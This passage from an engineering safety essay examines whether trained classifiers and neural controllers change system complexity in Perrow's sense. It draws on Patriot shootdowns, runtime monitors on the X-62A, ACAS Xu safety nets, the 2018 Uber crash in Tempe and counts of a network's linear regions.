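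*Normal Accidents*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), instead calls a system complex in Perrow's sense when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. On this **comprehension reading**, complexity depends partly on what people know, so an opaque part could increase complexity without adding a link between parts.

Perrow's list of the traits of complex systems, in *Accidents, Normal*, contains some of each. The table applies the list to a trained classifier with the same inputs, outputs and speed as the old rule set:

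| Trait of complex systems | Does the replacement change it? |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | No |
| Common-mode connections (one part serves several others) | No |
| Interconnected subsystems | No |
| Few possible substitutes | No |
| Feedback loops | No |
| Multiple controls that interact | No |
| Indirect information | Perhaps, if crews could previously see which rule produced a label |
| Limited understanding | Yes, if people can predict the new classifier less well |

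Six of the eight traits stay the same, but Perrow doesn't say how much weight each one carries.

Perrow's examples suggest that whether an interaction counts as complex depends a good deal on whether operators understand it. If a crane's cable snaps and the load hits a boiler below, the event is outside the normal production sequence, but Perrow doesn't count it as a complex interaction because the operator can see exactly what will happen. He also says that complex interactions may be ones that designers intended but operators find unfamiliar.

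In another example, people misunderstood how a single part behaved. During start-up at a chemical plant, the operators had to reduce the pressure of the fuel gas. The written procedure was based on the assumption that this would directly change the temperature of the gas leaving the reformer, the unit they were heating. Over part of the range it didn't, because there was too little air to burn the extra fuel, which passed unburned into the next section. An operator who watched only the temperature could easily misjudge the pressure. Perrow's account of the accident includes the "lack of understanding of the particular dynamics of small parts of the system". The unburned fuel also created an unplanned link, so the example doesn't cleanly separate the two readings. But a classifier could have a similar flaw if it responded steadily to most angles of descent and oddly to a few.

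### Who has to understand the classifier

The people who most need to understand a system accident are those who must act while it happens. Scharre writes that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant took eight minutes to discover a closed valve in the emergency cooling system, and 2 hours and 20 minutes to discover that a relief valve was stuck open.

The people who fired on the Tornado had about a minute at most, which was too little time to consult a rule set, and they saw only a symbol on a screen. A trained function would have been no more opaque to them than the rules were.

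Readable rules could have helped earlier, in training, because instructors can warn crews that a descending aircraft with no IFF reply may look like a missile. A learned function's mistakes may not follow a pattern that anyone can teach. The Army did not use this advantage of readable rules before the 2003 shootdowns.

Even if complexity means how hard a system is to understand, hand-written rules are not always simpler, as TCAS showed. A trained function whose score changes gradually might be easier to predict than hundreds of rules with abrupt limits and forgotten exceptions.

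The comprehension reading fits Perrow's examples better, especially the crane. The argument for unchanged complexity therefore holds only if the new classifier has the same inputs, outputs and speed as the old one and is also at least as predictable to the people who work with it.

### Removing links

Perrow writes in *Normal Accidents* that many production processes probably began with high interactive complexity and tight coupling, and that experience and better design then reduced both. His example is air traffic control. He credits its improvement to better organisation and "technological fixes", and elsewhere mentions separation rules and narrow routes.

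Dulac and colleagues describe how air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors that don't interact and tightly control how aircraft pass from one to the next. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake, and reserve parts of the airspace for particular kinds of flying.

A new classifier could also remove links. Suppose an old rule set needs data from a neighbouring unit and produces wrong labels when the connection fails. If a trained classifier can label tracks using only the battery's own radar, a failed connection can no longer cause a wrong label. This would reduce complexity on Perrow's terms, but the reduction would come from the change of inputs, and a programmer who found good enough rules for the radar data could achieve the same.

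Removing a link doesn't necessarily make a system safer. In the invented example, engineers could take the IFF reply out of the classifier and leave the crew to check it. The rule set would then mislabel 1 flight in 100. If the crew always held fire on seeing a valid reply, a wrong label and a silent transponder would still coincide once in 10,000 flights. The analyst's estimate would now be correct, but the crew would shoot down just as many jets. They would also see 100 times as many jets mislabelled as missiles, and might start to miss some of the replies.

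A more accurate classifier could make this simpler arrangement worthwhile. If a trained function mislabelled only 1 flight in 5,000 from radar data alone, and its mistakes were independent of transponder failures, the dangerous combination of a mislabelling and a transponder failure would occur once in 500,000 flights. So people who want better classifiers and people who want simpler arrangements may sometimes need each other's work.

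Another of Perrow's examples counts against the claim that the insides of a part don't matter. He says that the jet engine is less complex and more linear than the piston engine. An engine is one part to someone designing an aircraft, but a system of many parts to someone designing the engine. Similarly, a rule set is one part of the weapon, but it is a system to a programmer who has to maintain 200 interfering rules. Replacing the rules might reduce complexity for the programmer and leave it unchanged for the crew. Anyone who says that complexity has or hasn't changed therefore needs to say which system they mean.

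### Adding links

A trained function can also connect parts that look separate on a diagram. Suppose two air-defence systems use different classifiers, each of which mislabels 1 friendly jet in 100. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same jet in 1 case out of 10,000. But if both classifiers learned from the same collection of tracks, and a gap in it makes them mislabel the same jets, accounting for half of each one's errors, both will be wrong in about 1 case out of 200, or 50 times as often.

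A command post that treats two matching reports as confirmation would be badly misled. Something similar happened before the F/A-18 shootdown, when reports from two Patriot batteries reinforced each other, although the cause in that case was probably radar interference.

In a common-mode failure, as engineers call it, one cause disables several apparently independent parts. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. After an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, waves more than 40 feet high came over its 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators. He worries that a flaw in one autonomous weapon would exist in every weapon of the same type, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

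But copies of a hand-written program also share their flaws, so replacing the same rule set in every battery with the same network doesn't create a new common cause of failure unless the network shares training data with something that used to provide an independent check.

Training can add a feedback loop too. Suppose crews usually accept the classifier's labels, and the Army uses their decisions to label new training examples. The classifier would then learn its own mistakes as correct answers. Training the tracker and classifier together would create another link, because a change to one could alter what the other had learned.

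The condition that inputs stay the same may also be hard to maintain. Leveson, in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, writes that software allows "unprecedented complexity and coupling". One reason is that connecting one program to another takes little more than a few lines of code. Adding an input to a trained function can be even easier, because nobody has to write rules for using that input. For instance, engineers who wanted a classifier to catch Patriot's ghost tracks would have good reason to give it the positions and timing of nearby radars. The classifier might improve, but it would then depend on data about other batteries.

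Engineers may respond to such risks by adding a backup, but Perrow warned that backups add parts that can themselves interact. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept the warning but think it made Perrow too pessimistic, because engineers can also make a system safer by removing a hazard, simplifying the design or loosening its coupling. In air defence, the safe corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended for returning aircraft would do some of this without changing the classifier.

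### Can anyone measure it?

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that Perrow's theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, has ill-defined concepts, and is wrong in some crucial respects. The lack of clear definitions is a serious problem here, because without them nobody can check a claim that complexity hasn't changed.

Researchers disagree even about how to classify well-known systems. Some have studied air traffic control as an example of a complex, tightly coupled system that works safely. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is neither complex nor tightly coupled by Perrow's definitions, so its good safety record isn't evidence against his theory.

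*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short engineering commentary, raises the related difficulty that an analyst can treat the interface between two parts as a component itself. A harmful interaction between the parts then becomes a failure of that component. Whether an accident was a system accident may therefore depend on how the analyst divided up the system.

Sammarco, who worked on mining safety for the US government, tried to make the idea measurable in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005). The paper distinguishes a system's internal complexity, meaning its structure, from its external complexity, meaning how predictable, observable and usable the system is for an operator. These correspond fairly closely to the structural and comprehension readings.

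To measure structure, he modelled what a system's software must do but left out how the code does it. The model is a graph in which each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it. The number of arrows into a point is the number of variables that control it, and the number of arrows out is the number that rely on it.

In the invented missile classifier, four arrows lead into the label, from speed, altitude, descent and the IFF reply. If the crew's display also shows the IFF reply, two arrows lead out of that reply. Replacing the rules with a trained function leaves these counts unchanged, while adding data from another radar would raise them. This is probably the most precise version of the argument that replacement leaves complexity unchanged. The argument works because the method doesn't measure the code, so it leaves out any complexity that comes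 from the code being opaque.

Sammarco then asked 32 people to operate two versions of a simulated lighting control system, one more complex than the other. Half used the complex version first. Participants rated the complex version as less predictable, observable and usable, and 5 of his 15 measures of structure correlated with the ratings. So structure seems to affect how well people understand a system. But the participants judged only how the system behaved and had no need to look at its code. They would presumably have given the same ratings to hand-written and trained versions that behaved alike.

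Ratings of a lighting system are also only indirect evidence about accidents. Frederick Wolf's study of oil refineries, which Sammarco summarises, provides more direct evidence. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions. Wolf calculated complexity from the number of processing units, pipes and connection points, so his index can't be applied to a Patriot battery. But the study suggests that Perrow's terms can help predict accidents once someone defines them for a particular industry.

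### When engineers are reasonably wrong

Even if a trained function preserved every link and was just as predictable in tests, it could still introduce a danger that Perrow's theory largely leaves out. Downer calls the result an epistemic accident, which happens when engineers rely on a belief that is logical and well supported but turns out to be false.

In 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii, and a flight attendant was swept out and killed. The designers had divided its skin into small panels, bounded by straps meant to stop a tear from spreading. They expected any rupture to be small and to reveal the damage before it became dangerous. But salt water had corroded the joints and metal fatigue had cracked the panels, and the straps didn't contain the tear.

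Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with Perrow's normal accidents, which are unlikely to recur because they need an unlucky combination of small failures. Epistemic accidents are likely to recur because every copy of the design rests on the same false belief. They are also more likely in highly innovative systems, and engineers learn something new from them.

Learned components fit this description better than they fit Perrow's. Engineers might believe, with good evidence, that a classifier that performs well on two similar tracks will also perform well on anything in between. If they were wrong, every battery with that classifier could make the same error without any unusual combination of failures. An old rule set may contain more mistakes, but engineers have had longer to find them. This is a good reason to be cautious about a new technology even when the arrangement of the system stays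 the same, though it weakens as engineers gain experience.

### Ding's case for looking at development

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that researchers who use Perrow's theory start too late, because they study how a military operates a system even though many of the important decisions came years earlier. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions came at the concept stage.

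Military software projects typically follow a "waterfall" process, in which the military specifies its requirements and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the software in sequence. The people who will operate the software often try it only near the end, when major changes are expensive. Ding argues that this process causes accidents because it produces confusing displays, gives developers fewer chances to discover hidden problems, and leaves known problems unfixed.

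His clearest example is the Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. A Patriot battery failed to intercept it because a timing error in the software had grown during long continuous operation. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction, but they hadn't made it a priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The accident was not hard to understand, and talking with the crews might have prevented it.

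Ding accepts that Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown fairly well, since the ghost tracks came from an unexpected interaction between radars. He thinks it explains much less about the Tornado shootdown, because both operators and pilots knew about Patriot's identification problems. Perrow's own account supports him, since it says nobody does anything seriously wrong in the purest kind of system accident. That is hard to say of the Tornado case, because the army had seen the fault in tests and neither fully corrected it nor warned its crews.

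Other cases are less clear. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system may have automatically given the airliner a new track number. When the crew asked about the old number, it may already have belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, which would explain why several crew members reported that the airliner was descending. This looks like one of Perrow's unplanned interactions. Ding replies that the developers should have foreseen the danger and made the system alert operators to the change. Perhaps so, but Downer points out that the small irregularities that lead to a normal accident look significant only in hindsight.

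Ding's evidence is three sets of accidents and one success, a flight-planning tool the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When the tool struggled with the number of flights, its developers worked with users and made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission. He doesn't compare accident rates across many projects, so his cases can show how a waterfall process contributes to accidents but not how much it increases their frequency.

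Ding himself says the two theories are also compatible, because a poor development process can leave a military with a complex, tightly coupled system. Under his theory, an important question for learned components is how quickly operators' complaints lead to a change in the classifier. Quick retraining, as with the compressed ACAS Xu networks, could help, but somebody still has to pass on the complaint and act on it.

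## Whether the hand-written code disappears

When engineers replace a rule set with a trained classifier, they usually add something else too, because the classifier needs its inputs in a particular form and nobody can check it by reading it. These additions can change the system's arrangement, so it helps to count the parts and links before and after.

### A count for the invented classifier

Suppose the missile classifier has grown to 200 hand-written rules but still has only four inputs: speed, altitude, descent and the IFF reply. Four links lead into it, and one carries the label to the crew's display. Engineers now replace the rules with the small trained function. The tracker reports speed in metres a second, but the function expects hundreds of metres a second, so they write a short piece of code to rescale the measurements. Then they add three safeguards:

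- a range check, with one rule for each measurement, that rejects tracks unlike any in the training data
- a rule that a valid IFF reply always blocks the missile label
- a fallback classifier that supplies the label when the range check rejects a track

They also need a selector to decide which output reaches the display. Leaving out the code for rescaling and selecting, the count looks like this:

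| Arrangement | Hand-written rules | Parts | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule set | 200 | 1 | 5 |
| Trained function with rescaling | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| With all safeguards, and the four-condition missile rule as fallback | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| With all safeguards, and the old rule set as fallback | 204 | 6 | 20 |

With the short fallback, nearly all the rules disappear, but there are four times as many links. That is simpler only if the 200 rules cause more trouble than the 15 extra links. With the old rule set as the fallback, the system gets more complex by every measure in the table, and programmers have to maintain the old rules as well as the trained function. The comparison slightly overstates the complexity that the trained function adds, since a careful programmer might have wanted a range check on the old rules too.

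Real designs contain similar parts. MathWorks, an engineering software company, documents a model of a fixed-wing aircraft that uses the ACAS Xu networks. One block of the model turns headings and positions into the geometric inputs the networks need and converts between metric and imperial units. Another block rejects the networks' output when the inputs fall outside the range the networks were designed for.

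Learned components also add equipment and routines outside the weapon to collect and label examples, train the function and deliver the result. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, describe how delivery could go wrong. A weapon aboard a ship needs new training data, but a poor connection keeps interrupting the download. Someone has also misplaced the checksums, the numbers that would reveal a damaged file, so the crew believes the download is good. The weapon might then malfunction unpredictably. Damaged hand-written code would be dangerous too, but if retraining makes updates more frequent, there are more chances for damage.

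Engineers may also run a new component in shadow mode, recording its outputs without acting on them. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes using such records to estimate the component's reliability separately for each kind of situation. In its example, rain, wind and time of day each have two values, which gives eight situations. Ten such conditions would give 1,024, and other software would have to recognise which situation the system was in.

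### How a runtime monitor works

A **runtime monitor** is a separate check, usually hand-written, that overrides a component's output when the output breaks a limit. If a neural network is flying an aircraft that must stay above 1,000 metres, the monitor needs three things.

A trusted backup controller might be a short program that levels the wings and pulls up. Engineers can analyse it with ordinary methods because it does only one job. In this example, it can reduce the aircraft's rate of descent by 20 metres a second each second.

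To decide when to switch to the backup, the monitor repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup took over. For example, an aircraft descending at 100 metres a second would need five seconds to level off and would lose 250 metres, so it has to start pulling up at 1,250 metres or higher to stay at or above 1,000 metres. If the monitor checks once a second, the aircraft could lose another 100 metres before the next check. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at any height below 1,350 metres.

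In the recovery path, the backup brings the aircraft to level flight, and the monitor returns control to the network once there is enough height to spare. Without that margin, control could switch between the backup and the network every second.

The monitor needs only data on the aircraft's position, its motion and what the backup can do, so it doesn't examine the network's weights.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express the switching condition as a formula. With slightly simplified symbols, the safety margin of a state x is

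m(x) = min { h(x₀), …, h(x_T), b(x_T) }

Here x₀ to x_T are the predicted states during T seconds of the backup manoeuvre, starting from x. The function h is positive inside the limits and negative outside them, and b is positive only where the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, such as in steady level flight. If the margin is positive, the backup would keep the aircraft within the limits for all T seconds and end in a state where b is positive. For the descending aircraft at 1,300 metres, the lowest predicted height is 1,050 metres, so if h is the height above the floor, its smallest value is 50 metres.

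Their system, called Guardrails, gradually mixes more of the backup's command into the pilot's as the margin shrinks, rather than switching abruptly. They tested it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can run experimental flight software. In 14 scenarios over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-forces, altitude and permitted airspace, and Guardrails prevented it every time.

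The pilot in those tests was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor supervising a neural network, but in a simulation of the X-62A.

### Whether the monitor limits the harm

The main argument for a monitor is that its limit holds however strangely the network behaves, which could greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000, and the monitor misses fewer than 1 dangerous command in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, both will happen on fewer than 1 flight in 10 million. Testing the whole system to that standard would take about 30 million clean flights. If the parts were tested separately, the network would need about 3,000 clean flights and the monitor would have to catch about 30,000 dangerous commands without a miss, at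 95 per cent confidence for each.

A monitor can also make retraining less burdensome. The X-62A has safety trips, which disconnect experimental software when the aircraft exceeds set limits. According to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, the trips let the team fly a learned pilot, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Without them, every retrained version might need a much longer review before flight.

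Perrow, however, warned that safety devices can themselves cause accidents, as when a zirconium plate blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor. Software monitors can add complexity too, as *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) shows. This hazard analysis covers a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted one. One software monitor would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside its permitted airspace. A second would watch limits such as airspeed and angle of attack, and a human safety pilot could take over at any time.

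The design has 17 signals linking the network, the monitors, the people on board and other equipment inside the wingman. Removing the collision and airspace monitor would eliminate four of them. The hazard analysis also added to the total, since it helped show that six of the signals were needed.

The monitor could fail in several ways. It might produce no output, miss a dangerous command, interfere with a safe one, or trigger a manoeuvre that injured the pilot or damaged the aircraft. It also has to stay within the second monitor's limits, or one could trigger the other. If someone moved the airspace boundary during the flight, the aircraft might already be too close to the new boundary to stay inside it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore added a check on new boundary settings before they reach the monitor.

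The more serious problem is that the network and both software monitors receive the same position reports. If a report put the lead aircraft in the wrong place, the network might steer towards it and the collision monitor might detect no danger. The two failures would not be independent, and the estimate of 1 flight in 10 million would be far too low. A written IFF check on Patriot's classifier would also have depended on faulty input, and would not have saved the Tornado, because the jet sent no reply for the check to use.

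A monitor also depends on its model of the aircraft. If a heavy load meant the pull-up could slow the descent by only 16 metres per second each second, the aircraft would lose about 312 metres from its starting height of 1,250 metres and go 62 metres below the floor.

Most of these faults would leave the aircraft no worse off than if it had no monitor, because the network's dangerous command would go through either way. A monitor adds danger mainly when it takes control unnecessarily, or when people rely on it and reduce other precautions. The case for a monitor seems strong if the aircraft has a well-tested backup manoeuvre.

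It is weaker for air defence, because a track classifier has no safe default equivalent to level flight. Changing a doubtful missile label to "aircraft" protects a friendly jet but exposes the battery if the track really is a missile. Holding fire and asking the crew may be the best fallback, but the crew that fired on the Tornado had at most a minute to decide.

### The X-62A's 100,000 lines

The X-62A has also carried machine-learned pilots in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

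The figure suggests that putting a learned pilot into an aircraft takes a lot of conventional programming, but it doesn't show that the aircraft ended up with 100,000 more lines of code. It counts changes, so a line that programmers rewrote five times might count five times. DefenseScoop (2024) says the team made the changes over time to improve the tools, but neither it nor Kohler separates work on the learned pilots from work on the safety trips or the aircraft's other systems. There is also no earlier rule-based version to compare with, because the learned pilots took over a human's job.

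Safety pilots on board could disconnect the learned pilot but never had to during the dogfights, even when the two aircraft flew nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet of each other. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, the absence of any disconnections would still be consistent with safety pilots having to step in on about 13 per cent of flights.

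### Keeping part of the table

ACAS Xu is a better before-and-after comparison, because its neural networks replace a table whose contents engineers know exactly. The networks are much smaller than the table but don't always give the same advice. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found situations in which an early version of the networks allowed a collision.

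Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed supplementing the networks with a **safety net**, a stored set of table entries for situations where the networks' advice might differ from the table's. Engineers identify these situations by comparing the two before the system flies. In flight, a check module uses the stored advice if the current situation matches an entry in the safety net, and otherwise runs the network.

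In Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
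| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The networks for climbs and descents get about 98 per cent of situations right. The remaining 2 per cent are stored as a list of over 800,000 exceptions, which takes up 99.4 per cent of the space. Nobody has to write or maintain this list by hand, because a computer generates a new one whenever engineers retrain the networks. A more compact format would also avoid much of the storage, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that it would shrink the whole climb-and-descent system to about 20 MiB.

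The combined system matches the table in every listed situation, however poor the networks are, because worse networks only need more stored entries. Between listed situations, it uses the nearest one. A full version of ACAS X would need a considerably larger safety net, since both aircraft in the simplified system for turns always fly at 200 feet a second.

A second comparison suggests that the networks may not be needed at all. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, turned the ACAS Xu tables for horizontal avoidance into decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, like a large set of if-then rules, except that branches leading to identical tests share a single copy. There is one table for each of the five possible previous advisories, and the sizes below are for one table:

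| Version | Size | Always matches the table's advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | yes |
| Networks alone | 0.5 MB | no |
| Networks with a safety net | at least 65 MB | yes |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | yes |

The 65 MB figure that Boniol and colleagues use comes from earlier work that held one input fixed, so the full figure could be higher. They argue that a safety net offsets part of compression's benefit and makes the overall design more complex.

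They also tested five of the 45 small networks that Julian and colleagues had trained. The networks matched the table 92 to 99 per cent of the time in situations that needed no turn, but only 57 to 70 per cent of the time when the table called for one. A high average can therefore hide poor agreement in the situations that matter most, although a different turn isn't necessarily unsafe.

The decision diagrams store only the best advisory, not the scores behind it, so they can't yet handle several approaching aircraft at once, which requires combining scores. Leaving out the scores also makes the size comparison with the original table somewhat unfair.

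The five diagrams, the smallest version that always gives the table's advice, become about 1.5 million lines of generated C code, plus a few hundred lines to run them. Lines of code are a poor measure of complexity when a computer writes the code and can check all its answers against a table.

A track classifier can't have a safety net of this kind, because engineers can't list its mistakes without a table of correct answers.

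### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The case is useful here because much of the trouble arose from the interaction between the software that labelled objects and the software that used the labels.

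The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. At 40 miles an hour, the car was then about 100 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the system changed its label for her several times. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the system reset its tracking with every new label. A person walking at a normal pace covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, which would be obvious in a continuous track. Each reset discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving into the car's path.

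With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the system treated the woman as a stationary object and planned to swerve around her. It then identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these features behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. It alerted the safety driver, who had been watching a video, about 0.2 seconds before impact.

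Engineers usually train the software that labels objects, but people had decided that a new label should erase an object's history and that the emergency manoeuvres should be switched off. If the tracker had kept the old positions, the changing labels might have done much less harm.

Emergency braking would have acted like a runtime monitor, but the developers removed it because it was unreliable, much as some operators turned off TCAS advisories near parallel runways. KPBS (2019) reported that the remaining braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. When the car began to slow gradually, with 1.2 seconds left, it was about 21 metres from Herzberg. A car typically needs slightly more than that to stop from 40 miles an hour, so full braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made the impact much slower. Without emergency braking, the system depended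 on a human driver, and Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months earlier.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The company had made extensive changes by then, so this doesn't show how much a better classifier would have achieved alone.

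### Checkpoints between stages

One way to avoid faulty handovers is to train a single model to do the whole job, from sensor readings to the final decision. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that these end-to-end models leave no intermediate steps to check. Machine translation, for example, used to take several steps, such as identifying parts of speech, choosing words in the other language and giving them the right endings. Each step needed its own checks, which could catch an error before it reached the next one. A single network now does all of this.

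An end-to-end model for air defence might take radar echoes and produce only the label "missile" or "aircraft". It would have no separate track showing the object's speed and height, so neither the software nor the crew could detect that a supposed missile was flying at the speed of a jet. This kind of check may have saved the second F/A-18 in 2003, when a Patriot crew examined its flight data and held fire.

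A checkpoint helps only if somebody uses it, though, and nobody made this check before the launch that destroyed the first F/A-18. Information can also be lost between stages. In Tempe, it was lost between labelling and tracking, and an end-to-end model might have kept it. Bianchi and colleagues argue from how such systems are built and don't compare accident rates, so their argument doesn't settle whether removing the checkpoints does more harm than removing the handovers prevents.

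Engineers could train an end-to-end model to display a speed and height alongside its label. But the model might not have used those numbers to choose the label, so a reasonable-looking track would be weaker evidence for the label than in a system where the classifier works from the track.

### How weapon safety reviews add parts

The X-62A is a test aircraft and the ACAS Xu safety nets are research prototypes, so neither shows how much code a weapon in service would gain or lose. But Nagy and Miller describe a rule that encourages US Navy engineers to add parts around a learned component. Reviewers can class a weapon function as critical if its failure would be likely and serious enough, and the military safety standard then requires a meticulous check of the function's code. Nagy and Miller consider this check impractical for learned components, so they propose involving a person in the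 function, which lowers its rating enough that the check is no longer required.

They illustrate this with a delivery robot. Its operator can use on-screen controls to take over the steering, confirm the recipient by sight, cancel the delivery, or abort the operation. The operator can also switch recipient recognition or navigation from a learned method to a traditional one. Switching works only if the traditional software is still installed, as in the last row of the invented count, where all 200 old rules remain.

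Involving a person doesn't guarantee that the person will catch the errors, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

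## Whether a trained network is simpler inside and can be proved safe

Nagy and Miller believe that a meticulous check of a learned component's code is impractical. Engineers can still measure how complicated a network's behaviour is without reading its code, and they can sometimes prove that it will never make a particular kind of mistake.

### Four measures of one small network

The missile rule has four yes-or-no conditions. These can combine in 16 ways, and only one combination gives the label "missile", so a reviewer can check them all in a minute or two.

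Suppose engineers replace the rule with a neural network that takes the same four inputs. It has two hidden layers of eight units each between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results to a constant. It passes on the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The first layer has 8 × 5 = 40 weights and constants, the second has 8 × 9 = 72, and the output has 9, for a total of 121 parameters.

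| Measure | Four-condition rule | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 6 | about 6, plus a file of numbers |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 5 | 4 |
| Parameters | 3 | 121 |
| Linear regions | at most 16 | at most 26,569 |

**Lines of code** measure how much code there is to read, but they leave out the file of parameters, which determines what the network does. Engineers could increase the number of parameters from 121 to a million without adding a line of code.

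**Cyclomatic complexity** is the number of decisions in a program plus one. The network's code might contain only three decisions: whether to go on to another layer, whether a total is negative, and whether the final score is above the threshold. The network therefore scores slightly better than the rule, and would still do so with a million parameters. This result is hard to take seriously because the measure counts the check for a negative total once, although 16 units make it separately for every track.

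**Parameter count** measures how many numbers a component holds, but not how they interact. The ACAS Xu table for turns holds about a thousand times as many numbers as the first network that Julian and colleagues trained to reproduce it. However, an engineer can check each table entry separately because it affects only nearby situations, while changing one weight in a network can alter its outputs over much of its range.

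**Linear regions** describe behaviour more directly. While no hidden unit switches between zero and a positive output, the whole network amounts to one weighted sum, like the invented missile function with its five numbers. A linear region is a set of inputs that share the same weighted sum. In a space of four inputs, each first-layer unit switches along one flat boundary, and eight such boundaries create at most

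1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 163 regions

The terms are the numbers of ways to choose none, one, two, three or four of the eight boundaries. The second layer can divide each region into at most 163 smaller ones, so the limit for both layers is 163 × 163, or 26,569. The formula in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the same limit. The true limit for this classifier is lower, because an IFF reply is either valid or not. With that input fixed, only three inputs can vary, and the same calculation gives at most 8,649 regions for each of the two cases, or 17,298 in all.

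For the short rule, the table counts the 16 combinations of answers, since the label can't change within any of them. A set of 200 rules, each testing a different limit, could divide the possible tracks into about 620,000 boxes if the limits were spread evenly over speed, altitude and descent. On this measure the small network is far more complicated than the short rule and much simpler than the 200-rule set, though a network this small might not be able to do the larger set's job.

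### How many regions training produces

Trained networks use far fewer regions than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, argue that a network with random starting weights has, on average, at most about

(number of units)^(number of inputs) / (number of inputs)!

regions, however its units are arranged in layers. For 16 units and four inputs, that is 65,536 / 24, or roughly 2,700, about a tenth of the maximum.

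They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions on flat slices through the space of possible images. Early in training the count dipped slightly, then recovered, but it never grew dramatically. It also stayed close to its starting value when the networks were trained to memorise random data, a task that more regions should have made easier. A unit has to switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes to create many regions. That requires very large or closely coordinated weights, which training seems to have trouble producing.

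A network may have few regions because it has found a simple solution or because it has failed to learn. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on increasing numbers of randomly labelled points. Networks trained on the harder tasks had markedly fewer regions, and in the hardest cases they often failed to separate the labels properly.

Qi and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of straight pieces in a network's output when its inputs change along a straight line. For the small missile network, the limit is 9 × 9 = 81 pieces. If an engineer varied only the angle of descent, the network's score could change slope at up to 80 angles, while the hand-written rule has a single cutoff at 20 degrees.

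A region count can overstate a network's complexity, because neighbouring regions can have almost identical weighted sums. A network with 2,700 regions might give the same label in every one. Exact counts are also hard to compute for larger networks, as *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows.

### Why coverage rules say little about a network

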